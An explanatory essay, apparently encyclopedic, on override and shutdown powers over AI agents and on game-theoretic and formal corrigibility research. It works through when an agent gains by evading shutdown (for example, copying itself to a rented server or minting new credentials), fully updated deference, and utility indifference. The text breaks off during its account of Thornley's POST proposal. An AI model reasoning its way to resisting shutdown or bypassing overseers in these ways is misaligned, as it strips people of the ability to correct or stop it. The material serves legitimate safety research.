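# Override and shutdown powers over AI systems: cooperative and unilateral control

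## What stopping an AI system means, and whose cooperation it needs

Override and shutdown powers let people interrupt an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is already running. An operator can either tell the system to stop and rely on it to comply, or take away something it needs in order to act, such as a password, a network connection, a chip or electrical power. In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (cited in Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, *The Off-Switch Game*, 2016).

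The question has become practical with the spread of *agents*, systems that plan and carry out tasks in many steps, with little human involvement, using tools such as email, files and rented servers. In a hypothetical example, a wholesale firm runs an agent that reads its purchasing inbox, writes to suppliers, and starts servers in the firm's cloud account when there are many orders to process. The agent uses a large language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. The firm rents access to the model from the developer that trained it. One morning a manager finds that the agent has sent a wrong price to two hundred suppliers and is working through the rest of the list.

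### Override, pause, shutdown and deletion

The manager's mildest option is to *override* the agent, which means giving a command that replaces or cancels what it is doing while it keeps running. She tells it to leave the suppliers alone and sort invoices instead. It keeps its accounts and its memory of the morning.

A *pause* suspends the work and keeps the agent's place in it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), which presents a design for software that supervises running agents, defines a pause precisely. The supervising software captures the execution state σ and holds it until a condition φ becomes true or, if the operator has set a time limit τ, until that limit runs out. Execution then resumes from σ. For example, φ might be "the manager has approved the new price". A time limit can restart the agent before anyone has decided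 that it should. If τ is one hour and the manager is away for longer, the wrong emails start going out again.

*Shutdown* stops the system reversibly and keeps its model and records. The agent's process ends, its logs and settings stay on disk, and it runs again only when someone starts it. *Deletion* destroys the stored model, the file of numerical "weights" that training produced, so that nobody can restart it. The wholesale firm cannot delete the model, because the developer holds the weights and uses them to serve other customers. The firm can erase only its own agent's settings and memory.

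Usage varies, and the phrase "kill switch" causes the most confusion. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, use it only for permanent destruction and use "off-switch" for a reversible suspension that stores weights and state. They compare the off-switch to quarantine or pre-trial detention, and add that digital systems already halt between clock cycles, so an off-switch only makes the halt longer. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers from a Georgetown University research centre, use "kill switch" for any rapid interruption of a harmful process. The American bills on "AI kill switches" follow this looser usage, and most of the measures they describe with the term are shutdown or something milder.

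None of these measures recalls the emails the agent has already sent, so the two hundred wrong prices stay in the suppliers' inboxes. Messages it has scheduled may still go out, and the servers it rented keep running and costing money. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technologies, Perez (2026) argues that stopping any agent cleanly requires closing each task already scheduled and each instruction already sent. Engineers aim for a *safe state*, in which the halted system and whatever depends on it do no further harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes reversing an agent's actions in "interruptibility", alongside pausing, redirecting and stopping it, and makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for the reversal.

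### What the model produces and what the software does

Sending the email to the two-hundredth supplier took two steps. The model wrote text that was in effect a request to send this message to this address. An ordinary program, which holds the password to the mail account, then read the request and sent the message. Perez bases much of his analysis on this division. A model's output, including output in which it resists shutdown, has no effect until a program executes it.

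A stop can therefore act on either the model's disposition or the program's permissions. In the first case, the developer trains the model, or the firm instructs it, to produce no further requests to send mail after reading "stop". In the second, the firm's administrator revokes the mail password, and any further requests the model produces fail. Revoking a credential, closing an account and cutting a connection are standard measures against conventional software, and they work whatever the model produces.

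Revoking an agent's credentials may not stop it, for two reasons. First, an agent usually runs on several programs at once (one that drives the model, others that connect it to each tool, and the services behind those tools), so revoking the mail password doesn't affect its access to the servers. Second, some permissions include the power to create more permissions. Suppose the firm gave its agent administrator rights over the cloud account. The agent could then request a second set of credentials, which the software would grant as routinely as any other request, and keep working after an administrator revoked the first set. This is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends that developers build stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as system-level privileges that the agent cannot tamper with.

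### Cooperative and unilateral stops

A *cooperative stop* works only if the system complies with it, while a *unilateral stop* works whatever the system chooses to do. The test is whether the stop would still take effect if the model produced the least helpful output it could. The manager's message fails this test, and so does a shutdown script that the agent itself has to run, even though the script is a technical measure. Revoking a password passes if the agent has no way to get another.

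Cooperation is useful even to an operator with a reliable unilateral stop, partly because unilateral measures can affect more than their target. As Feldgoise and colleagues note, an operator can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, and broader measures cause more disruption. A system that helps with its own shutdown can also finish the email it is writing, close the servers it opened and list what it has left undone, which it cannot do if its connection is simply cut. Alexander and Simon argue that switching off an advanced system that is actively resisting may be harder than completing the legal paperwork to switch off a cooperative one. They offer this as a comparison rather than a finding, and it concerns systems that do not yet exist, but it illustrates how much harder shutdown could become without cooperation.

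A compliant system may obey the wrong person. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

A government faces the same choice between asking and forcing when it wants a company to stop a system. Feldgoise and colleagues use the term "intervention owners" for the parties with technical control over a given means of stopping a system, who may or may not be its developer. A government seldom has that control, so it must either rely on *developer cooperation*, the company's willingness to carry out a stop, or compel the company by law. American officials did both in June 2026. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a Commerce Department letter that ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Perez recounts that OpenAI delayed a release at the government's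 request under voluntary agreements.

A government that compels a company to stop an AI system still needs the company to do it. Anthropic's staff had to carry out the order, and because they could not sort users by nationality, the company withdrew both models from everyone. To stop a system without its developer, a government would have to go to someone else who controls something the system needs, such as a cloud provider or an electricity supplier.

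Whether a company is willing to stop an AI system is separate from whether the system will comply. A company may refuse to stop a system that would obey a shutdown order. Even if the company is willing, the system may have copied itself to a server the company does not control. If the company refuses and the system also resists, a government has only the bluntest measures left.

### Perez's four questions

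Whether a stop is cooperative or unilateral does not settle who should order it, or when. Perez proposes four questions for any stop, whatever the technology:

1. *Technical affordances*: what can people interrupt, at what point, how fast, and with what harm to others?
2. *Interruption authority*: who may order the stop, under what conditions, and over whose objection?
3. *Epistemic triggers*: what evidence is enough to justify it?
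4. *Epistemic standing*: whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting it?

At the wholesale firm, the answers are spread across different people. A supplier is the first to notice that the price is wrong but has no authority over the agent. The manager has the authority but doesn't know the administrator's password. The administrator has the password but sees only an agent sending email, which is its job. The cloud provider could cut off everything but has no evidence that anything is wrong. Perez holds that this division is typical of agents, and that no single party has either the capacity or the authority to stop such a system entirely. The question about evidence is harder here because the agent may be able to alter the record of what it did.

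Feldgoise and colleagues draw up a similar list from an operational perspective. They ask, among other things, where the incident originates and which intervention would halt it with the least disruption. They also ask how anyone will verify that the stop has worked, which Perez's list of four leaves implicit.

### Why a goal can give a system reason to avoid shutdown

All this would matter less if AI systems were indifferent to being stopped. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) makes the best-known argument that they may not be. Its example is a chess-playing robot that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. The robot cannot play chess when it is off, so it gives a very low score to actions that would get it turned off. Omohundro concludes that without special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the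 same argument about a robot sent for coffee, which cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off and so has to disable its off-switch.

Neither version assumes fear or a survival instinct. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put it, a robot wholly indifferent between life and death must still avoid death if death would keep it from its goal. "Reason" here means only that one course of action scores higher than another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the comparison as an inequality:

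*V*(continue | *h*) > *V*(stop | *h*)

where *h* is everything that has happened so far, "continue" is a plan that keeps the system running, "stop" is a plan that accepts interruption, and *V* is the score that the system's criterion gives to each plan, costs included.

An example with invented numbers shows when the agent gains by evading shutdown. Its *payoffs*, the values it attaches to outcomes, are 10 for finishing the supplier list and 0 for leaving it unfinished. The manager will order a shutdown with probability 0.4. If the agent doesn't interfere, its *expected value*, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If copying itself to a rented server would cut the chance of an effective shutdown to 0.1, the expected value would rise to 0.9 × 10 = 9. The agent then gains by evading only if the drawbacks of doing so, measured on the same scale, total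 less than 3.

Several further conditions must hold before this arithmetic leads an actual system to resist being stopped. One is that continuing to run must serve the system's goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists ordinary cases where it does not: the task is finished, another system can take over, or the criterion itself favours authorised interruption. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, admits exceptions for what he calls perverse goals, such as turning oneself off, but thinks them irrelevant to most real systems.

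The philosopher David Thorstad raises a harder objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He argues that an agent may have many goals at once, and that respect for human preferences may be among them. Staying on could serve one goal without serving the whole set, so the argument needs a further premise about what the goals are and how much weight each has. Thorstad adds that the conclusion can support fears of human extinction only if it also holds in the particular situations where the agent's acts would bring about a catastrophe, and a catastrophe would defeat a great many goals.

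To act on a reason to avoid being stopped, a system also needs a policy that produces evasive behaviour and an available action that affects the stop. The wholesale firm's agent has such an action if it holds administrator rights over the cloud account, but without them it may have none, whatever its goals.

Omohundro's claim is more guarded than the chess robot example suggests. He calls the drives tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so resistance is a default that designers can change. In 2016 he wrote that he had seen no evidence that designing suitable goals is extremely hard, but that simple proposals tend to bring the same behaviour back in more complicated forms. Much of the dispute is about how widely that second observation applies.

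### Terms from game theory

The manager's choice may depend on what she expects the agent to do, but the numbers above are based on a fixed probability for that choice. Game theory studies choices that depend on what others are expected to do, and we need a few more of its terms.

A *dominant strategy* is a choice that does at least as well as any alternative whatever the other side does, and sometimes better. If evasion had no downside for the agent, and only finishing the list counted, evasion would be dominant. It would make no difference when the manager was not going to order a stop, and it would save the task when she was. With even a small downside, evasion would no longer be dominant, because it would leave the agent worse off when no order was coming.

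An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices, one for each side, from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. If the agent complies with every stop, the firm saves money by not buying extra locks. If the agent would lose more than it gained by evading a stop, it does best to comply. Complying and not buying extra locks then form an equilibrium. An equilibrium is not necessarily good; for example, two parties who each expect the other to attack may both do best to strike first.

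A *credible commitment* is a promise or threat that the other side has reason to believe will be carried out. Suppose the firm promises to restart the agent after an inspection. Once the agent is off, it cannot enforce the promise, and if restarting costs money, the firm has a motive to break it. The promise becomes more credible if an outside party keeps the saved copy and the firm must pay a penalty for breaking the agreement. Threats raise the same problem, since carrying one out often hurts the party that made it. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes how a machine that can rewrite its own goals could make its threats credible. The machine changes its goals so that it values retaliation, even when retaliating harms it, and lets its opponent see the change.

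## Game theory: when a system has reason to let itself be switched off

In the earlier arithmetic, the manager ordered a shutdown with a fixed probability of 0.4, whatever the agent was about to do. Her order therefore carried no information about the task, and evading it could only help the task. In practice, a manager usually stops an agent because she thinks something is wrong. If the agent's goal is to serve her but it is uncertain how, her order is evidence that it was about to do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised the *off-switch game* to work out when this evidence is worth more to a system than being free to continue.

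### The moves and the value of deferring

The game has two players, a robot and a human, who can stand for the wholesale firm's agent and its manager. The agent has one action available, such as sending out a new price list. Let *U* be the value of that action to the manager. She knows *U*, while the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent moves first and has three choices:

- It can *act* at once, which yields *U*. Disabling the off-switch is one way to do this, but any move that bypasses her counts.
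- It can *switch itself off*, which yields 0.
- It can *defer*, which means announcing the action and waiting. The manager then either switches it off, for 0, or lets it go ahead, for *U*.

Both players receive the same payoff, because the agent's goal is by construction whatever is good for the manager.

An agent that decides alone will act if the expected value of *U*, written E[*U*], is positive, and will switch itself off otherwise. Deciding alone is therefore worth max(E[*U*], 0). A manager who never errs permits the action exactly when *U* is positive, so deferring to her yields max(*U*, 0) in each case and E[max(*U*, 0)] on average. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* and never less than 0, its average cannot be less than either E[*U*] or 0:

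E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Deferring is strictly better whenever the agent thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the difference between the two sides Δ, the agent's incentive to leave the switch alone. They compare the result to the standard theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6, if the new prices are right, and −8 with probability 0.4, if they are wrong. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The incentive to defer, Δ, is 6 − 2.8 = 3.2, the expected loss that the manager prevents. A more confident agent still has an incentive to defer, but a weaker one. If it were 99% sure the prices were right, Δ would be 0.01 × 8 = 0.08.

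The agent has reason to leave the switch alone only because the manager tends to press it when the action is bad. That incentive disappears if shutdown doesn't depend on *U*. If a fault cut the agent's power at random 40% of the time while it waited, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68, and the agent would do better to act at once.

### When the human makes mistakes

Real managers err. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the prices are right or wrong. Deferring is then worth

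0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 8 × *e* = 6 − 9.2*e*

Deferring to the manager is worth less than acting alone (2.8) when her error rate *e* exceeds 3.2/9.2, or about 0.35. If she is wrong one time in five, deferring is worth 4.16, so the system still does better by asking her.

An agent that is certain of *U* is much less tolerant of human error. If it is sure that the list is worth +10, deferring yields 10 × (1 − *e*), which is less than 10 whenever the error rate *e* is above zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a system certain of the human's preferences does best to defer only if the human is perfectly rational. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off-switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

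They also study a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and an agent whose belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to defer then splits into two terms:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human permits an action worth *U*, and π′ is its slope, which measures how closely her decisions follow the action's value. *C* is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her judgement, which grows with the agent's uncertainty. The second term is the loss the agent would expect if she overruled it at random.

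Bell curves and a particular pattern of human error are convenient assumptions, and Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that the analysis doesn't need them. Five numbers settle the agent's choice, whatever the shape of its beliefs: the probability *p* that the action is good, the average gain *g* if it is good, the average loss *l* if it is bad, and the probabilities *r*₊ and *r*₋ that the human decides correctly in each of those cases. Deferring is worth

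*p* × *r*₊ × *g* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*₋) × *l*

For an agent that would otherwise act, deferring is better if the losses the human prevents exceed the gains she gives up by blocking good actions. In the price-list example, the condition is 3.2 × *r*₋ > 6 × (1 − *r*₊). The theorem as printed has *r*₋ where 1 − *r*₋ belongs, but its proof has the right term.

In this model, an overcautious overseer therefore weakens deference more than a lax one does. The agent has no reason to bypass a manager who never blocks a good list, even if she lets many bad ones through, but it does have a reason if she blocks more than 53% of the good lists while catching every bad one.

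Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who builds a robot for customers whose preferences are known only roughly. They find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty about those preferences matches what the evidence supports. Making it more uncertain than that would make it defer more but achieve less, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

Asking also takes up the human's time, which the original game does not count. In the price-list example, consulting a perfect judge is worthwhile only if the time it takes is worth less than 3.2. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to tasks with many steps, and includes the off-switch game as a one-step special case. Its system learns from rewards to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when it is safe. The system's incentive to permit oversight comes from those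 rewards, with no built-in uncertainty about what the human wants, so it defers well only if the rewards are well chosen.

### When the system knows more than the human

The human in the original game knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), each player sees only part of the situation. The best joint plan then sometimes has the robot bypass the human, even though the players still share a payoff and the human is still perfectly rational.

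Their main example is a file deletion game. A human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

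| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human refuses on version 1.0, where she faces an even chance of +3 or −5, and agrees on version 2.0, where she faces an even chance of −1 or +5. The average payoff is 1. In the best plan, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. When asked, the human still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, but the average payoff rises to 7/4. By the agreed payoffs, she is better off when the assistant runs legacy code without asking, even though she would rationally have stopped it half the time.

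Always deferring is optimal if the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, and never deferring is optimal if the reverse is true. Garber and colleagues show that telling the human more can nonetheless make the assistant defer less.

In a variant of the game, the human's system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. Code of type A is worth +1, −2 and +3 on these versions, and type B is worth −5, +3 and +3. If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by asking her before running either type, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number and the assistant still asks about both types, she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 1.1 and 2.0, for an average of 7/6. Her refusal on 1.0 avoids type B's −5 but also forfeits type A's +1. The assistant does better if it runs type A without asking and consults her only about type B, so her refusal blocks only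 the −5. The average payoff rises to 4/3, and the assistant consults the better-informed human about only half of the code.

Direct communication can likewise increase or reduce the assistant's deference. If the assistant can report everything it has seen, the human can safely make every decision. In the file deletion game, she would then permit only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. A channel too narrow for a full report may reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding a single message to the assistant's vocabulary turns an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does. The added message lets the two players coordinate on combinations of circumstances they could not previously single out, and the best of these may require less waiting.

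Optimal play is best for the human by definition, even when the system bypasses her. Garber and colleagues argue that people may still object to a system that avoids shutdown to maximise a payoff function, because the function may leave out part of what they want. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in the real world, but the examples show that a shared goal and a rational human are not enough to guarantee deference.

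### When the system learns what the human wants

So far the robot's uncertainty has been taken as given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, derive it from learning. In a *signalling game*, one player has private information and sends a message, and the other reads the message before acting. Here the human's message is a set of choices. In their example, a cook is given several pairs of butter amounts for a risotto and states which amount in each pair she prefers. The robot uses these choices to estimate her tastes, with a margin of error. It then makes a new recipe, keeps the old one, or defers to her.

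Benavoli and colleagues criticise the 2017 model because it represents a human who errs as someone trying to minimise her own utility, which they find artificial, and because its robot never learns anything about her preferences. In their model, the human tries to choose well but may confuse options of similar value. The main result still holds. The robot has no reason to disable the switch if the human is rational. If she is fallible, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and even then it may still disable the switch. The result also holds when the human has several competing criteria and cannot always rank two options.

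They then ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot received 30 noisy comparisons and chose what to do. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's tastes, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty by any of three methods sometimes did, and the choice of method made little difference. The first finding follows from the theorem, so the simulations illustrate it more than they test it. A routine choice of learning method can therefore make a system overconfident and remove its reason to defer, even if no designer intended this.

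If consulting the human takes any time or effort, a robot that is certain about what the human wants never defers, even to a human who makes no mistakes, because the answer would give it no new information.

Benavoli and colleagues count every failure to defer as disabling the off-switch, following the original game, where acting without asking and blocking the switch are the same move. An operator would want to distinguish between them, because an agent that sends a routine email unprompted may still stop when told to. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) separates the two by adding a shutdown instruction to the human's message and giving the robot distinct moves for blocking its shutdown and for causing it.

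### The objection from vanishing uncertainty

In these games, the robot defers only as long as the human's decision can give it new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their original paper, where the robot can learn about *U* only from the human's use of the switch. If the robot has other sources, it may do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

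Suppose the firm's old correspondence would show whether the new prices are right. An agent that disables the switch, reads the correspondence and then decides has an expected value of 6. An agent that defers to a manager who is wrong one time in ten has an expected value of 6 − 0.92 = 5.08.

The general form of this objection is called the problem of *fully updated deference*. The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a challenge from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's research group at Berkeley. A system that treats human behaviour as evidence about its goal can learn from everything people do, including behaviour unrelated to the switch. Once it has learned all it can, an order to stop no longer changes its estimate of what is good, so it has no more reason to obey than a system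 with a fixed goal. If it can foresee this, it also has a reason to avoid being stopped today, so that it can act on its better-informed goal later.

Designers cannot easily preserve a system's reason to defer by making its uncertainty about what people want permanent. If the system could learn nothing about what people want from their actions, it would also learn nothing when they pressed the switch, so it would have no reason to defer. It would average over the remaining possibilities and pursue the average as if it were a fixed goal.

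One reply is that a system that had correctly learned what people want would do it, so stopping it would usually be a mistake. In the example, the manager also gets the 6 that the agent gets by reading the correspondence, which is more than she would get by deciding herself. On this view, it is harmful for a system to stop deferring only if it has settled on the wrong answer about what people want.

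A second reply is that knowing what people want is different from knowing the facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot which knew the human's preferences exactly might still lack information she has, and so might choose an action she knows to be disastrous. In the file deletion game, for example, the assistant knows exactly what each outcome is worth to the human, but it still waits before running modern code because only she knows which version she has.

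The second reply weakens as systems gain more information than their overseers, because a system that already has all of its overseer's information has no need to consult them. The first reply remains, but it leaves open whether the system will have learned the right thing.

### When the system is wrong about what it is learning

The proofs above assume that the true goal is among the possibilities the system considers, and that the system weighs those possibilities correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), written with MIRI's support, examines what happens when these assumptions fail because a programmer has made a mistake. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers a human's goal while helping her achieve it. The off-switch game is part of this framework.

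In his game, a system chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value the risky plan has and recommends a plan. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the system's code makes it score the −50 outcome as +54. The faulty system therefore values the risky plan at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it chooses that plan whatever the human recommends, even if it learns which of the two values applies. The −50 outcome then occurs in 5% of all cases and lowers the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the best possible payoff of 2.

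Adding a shutdown button partway along the risky path doesn't help, because the faulty system still expects to gain by continuing. If the programmers instead hard-code the system to obey the button whatever its estimates, the human can recommend the safe plan and press the button if the system ignores her. This yields 1 in the 90% of cases where the code is sound and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. The benefit disappears if the system can find a route that avoids the point where the button works.

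A sign error is a simple example, and Carey doesn't estimate how common such errors are. He argues that operators need a shutdown button when their other safeguards have failed, but a system that defers out of uncertainty will respond to it only if its beliefs and its list of possible goals are sound. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise limits the result to systems whose uncertainty is *calibrated*, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right.

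As a remedy, Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that the system follow orders for a trial period while checking how well its model predicts them, and defer permanently if the predictions are poor. Carey responds with the example of a system whose software records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts every order perfectly, passes the trial, and then takes the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, it will ignore shutdown orders indefinitely. He concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, separate module that engineers can verify, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove that module.

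A system can also become impossible to correct without any bug in its code. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a robot that helps a person build a shape out of blocks. The person's target requires the next block to go at the side. The robot is also considering another shape, which needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. It interprets each of her moves as if she were working alone. If it starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, she cannot stop it from building that shape. If she places a block at the side, the robot's confidence in the right shape rises but stays below one half, because the move suits both shapes, and the robot completes the wrong one by putting the next block on top. If she places a block on top instead, the robot completes the wrong shape by adding one at the side.

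Their remedy is for the robot to assume that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. A move to the side is then evidence of which shape she wants, since she would have had less reason to make it if she had wanted the other one. They prove that in a class of tasks where each goal can be matched to a distinct action, the robot learns her goal in one step, however confident it was at first. The proof still requires the true goal to be on the robot's list, so it doesn't apply to a system with Carey's sign error.

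### Whose good the system pursues

These models also assume that the system's goal is the human's good, and their conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose the firm's agent values sending the price list at 10 whether the prices are right or wrong, perhaps because its training rewarded it for completing mailings. It can expect 10 from acting but only 6 from deferring, because a flawless manager would permit the mailing only 60% of the time. The agent is as uncertain about the prices as before, but that uncertainty no longer gives it any reason to wait. According to *The Veto Variable*, an agent that treats its goal as settled has no use for human correction and sees intervention only as interference.

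Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can reply that they were recommending a design. They argue that developers should build systems that are uncertain about their objectives and look to human behaviour for evidence, and they don't claim that systems trained in other ways will defer. The recommendation is reasonable, but following it requires giving a system the goal of serving people, and the theorem provides no way to do that or to check that it has been done. A system with some other goal would need another reason to comply, which might come from a design that makes it indifferent to being switched off or a bargain that gives it enough in return.

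## Formal designs for systems that accept, ignore or seek shutdown

The off-switch game gives a system reason to stop only while the order can teach it something. Researchers have therefore looked for goals and preferences under which a system would accept a stop for some other reason, even if its main goal is wrong. They call this property *corrigibility*. As Thorstad recounts, Nate Soares and colleagues defined it in 2015 by four conditions:

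- The system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

Much of the later work addresses a narrower task. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) describes it as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The competence requirement matters because a machine that does nothing would meet the other requirements.

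Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, represent the shutdown problem as a chain of causes. The system makes a first decision, a human responds, the system decides whether to obey, the system and any subagents shut down or keep running, and the human ends up better or worse off. Shutdown can fail at several of these steps. The wholesale firm's agent could hide the wrong prices so that the manager never gives the order to stop, ignore the order, or obey it while a copy keeps running on a rented server.

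### Utility indifference

An agent that maximises a number, its *utility*, has no reason to block its shutdown button if shutting down gives it as much utility as continuing. Stuart Armstrong's proposal, called *utility indifference*, adds a correcting term to the agent's utility to make the two equal. For example, if the agent expects 100 from continuing and 0 from shutting down, the designer adds 100 to the utility of shutting down. Blocking the button then gains the agent nothing, and if blocking lowers its utility by even 1, the agent leaves the button alone.

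A fixed top-up would soon fail. If the agent's prospects improved to 120, it would again gain 20 by blocking the button, and if they fell to 80, it would gain 20 by getting itself shut down. The correction therefore has to vary with the agent's situation. Let *N*(*a*) be the value the agent expects from continuing after it takes action *a*, *S*(*a*) the value of shutting down after it, and *p*(*a*) the probability that someone presses the button. The correcting term is *N*(*a*) − *S*(*a*), so the action is worth

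*p*(*a*) × [*S*(*a*) + *N*(*a*) − *S*(*a*)] + (1 − *p*(*a*)) × *N*(*a*) = *N*(*a*)

The probability of a press has dropped out of the calculation, so the agent ranks its actions as if nobody would ever press the button. This removes its reason to resist shutdown, but also any reason to maintain the button. If the button breaks and a repair costs 1, the agent leaves it broken, because it gets 100 that way and only 99 if it makes the repair. If deleting the shutdown service would save the firm 1 in cloud fees, the agent deletes it. It also won't take time to save its work before a stop, or to check that the programs it writes obey the button.

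Utility indifference thus fails the conditions on repairing safety measures and preserving the programmers' control. Thornley thinks the approach shows some promise but notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways agents designed this way fail to be shutdownable.

### Safely interruptible learning

Many agents have no utility function that a designer could correct by hand. They learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, a method called *reinforcement learning*, and frequent interruptions can distort what they learn. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) cites work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) on agents that do not learn to resist when humans modify their actions. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions do not teach it to avoid or seek further interruptions.

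Whether an agent has this property depends on its learning algorithm. Suppose the firm's agent can process orders by a fast method worth 10 or a slow one worth 6. The manager halts the fast method half the time, which leaves 0, and never halts the slow one. An algorithm called Sarsa values a step by the action that followed it, interruptions included. It scores the fast method at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent switches to the slow one and has learned to work where the manager doesn't interrupt. Another algorithm, Q-learning, values a step by the best action available afterwards. It scores the fast method at 10, provided the agent finishes often enough to learn what finishing is worth. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

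Their result covers interruptions that replace the agent's chosen action with another. If the agent instead records a stop as an event in the world, like a breakdown, Q-learning also gives the fast method a score of 5. An agent that plans ahead can still work out that a shutdown would leave its task unfinished, even if its learning history is undistorted.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley's theorems about planning agents explain why simple remedies keep failing. He considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed.

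Under the First Theorem, an agent that prefers the button to remain unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one. The theorem requires only that the agent has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead, favours better chances of getting what it prefers, and has no objection to manipulating the button as such.

The Second Theorem implies that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about the button. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run, it must prefer four facts in a long run to three in a short one. It can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a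 long one, and in the rest it has a reason to interfere with the button.

The Third Theorem concerns patience, the willingness to give up a little now for more later, which any useful agent will sometimes show. If the fact-finding agent would forgo 50 facts at the first step to discover 101 at the second, it will also forgo them to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. A more patient agent will give up more to prevent shutdown, so designers cannot assume that the sacrifice needed to interfere with the button will deter it.

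Developers might instead penalise interference during training. Thornley doubts that this can give real assurance, because developers cannot tell how general the resulting aversion is. An agent penalised for blocking access to a button may learn to avoid only that method and still mislead its overseers, enlist other agents or build a decoy button. The aversion may also be too weak to hold when the agent meets a larger opportunity than any in training. Thornley concludes that such training can be at most part of the solution.

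An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley found none that designers could clearly drop while keeping the agent both useful and shutdownable. He chose to investigate *completeness* further. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

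*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in a run. The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four in runs of the same length, but would have no preference between any two runs of different lengths.

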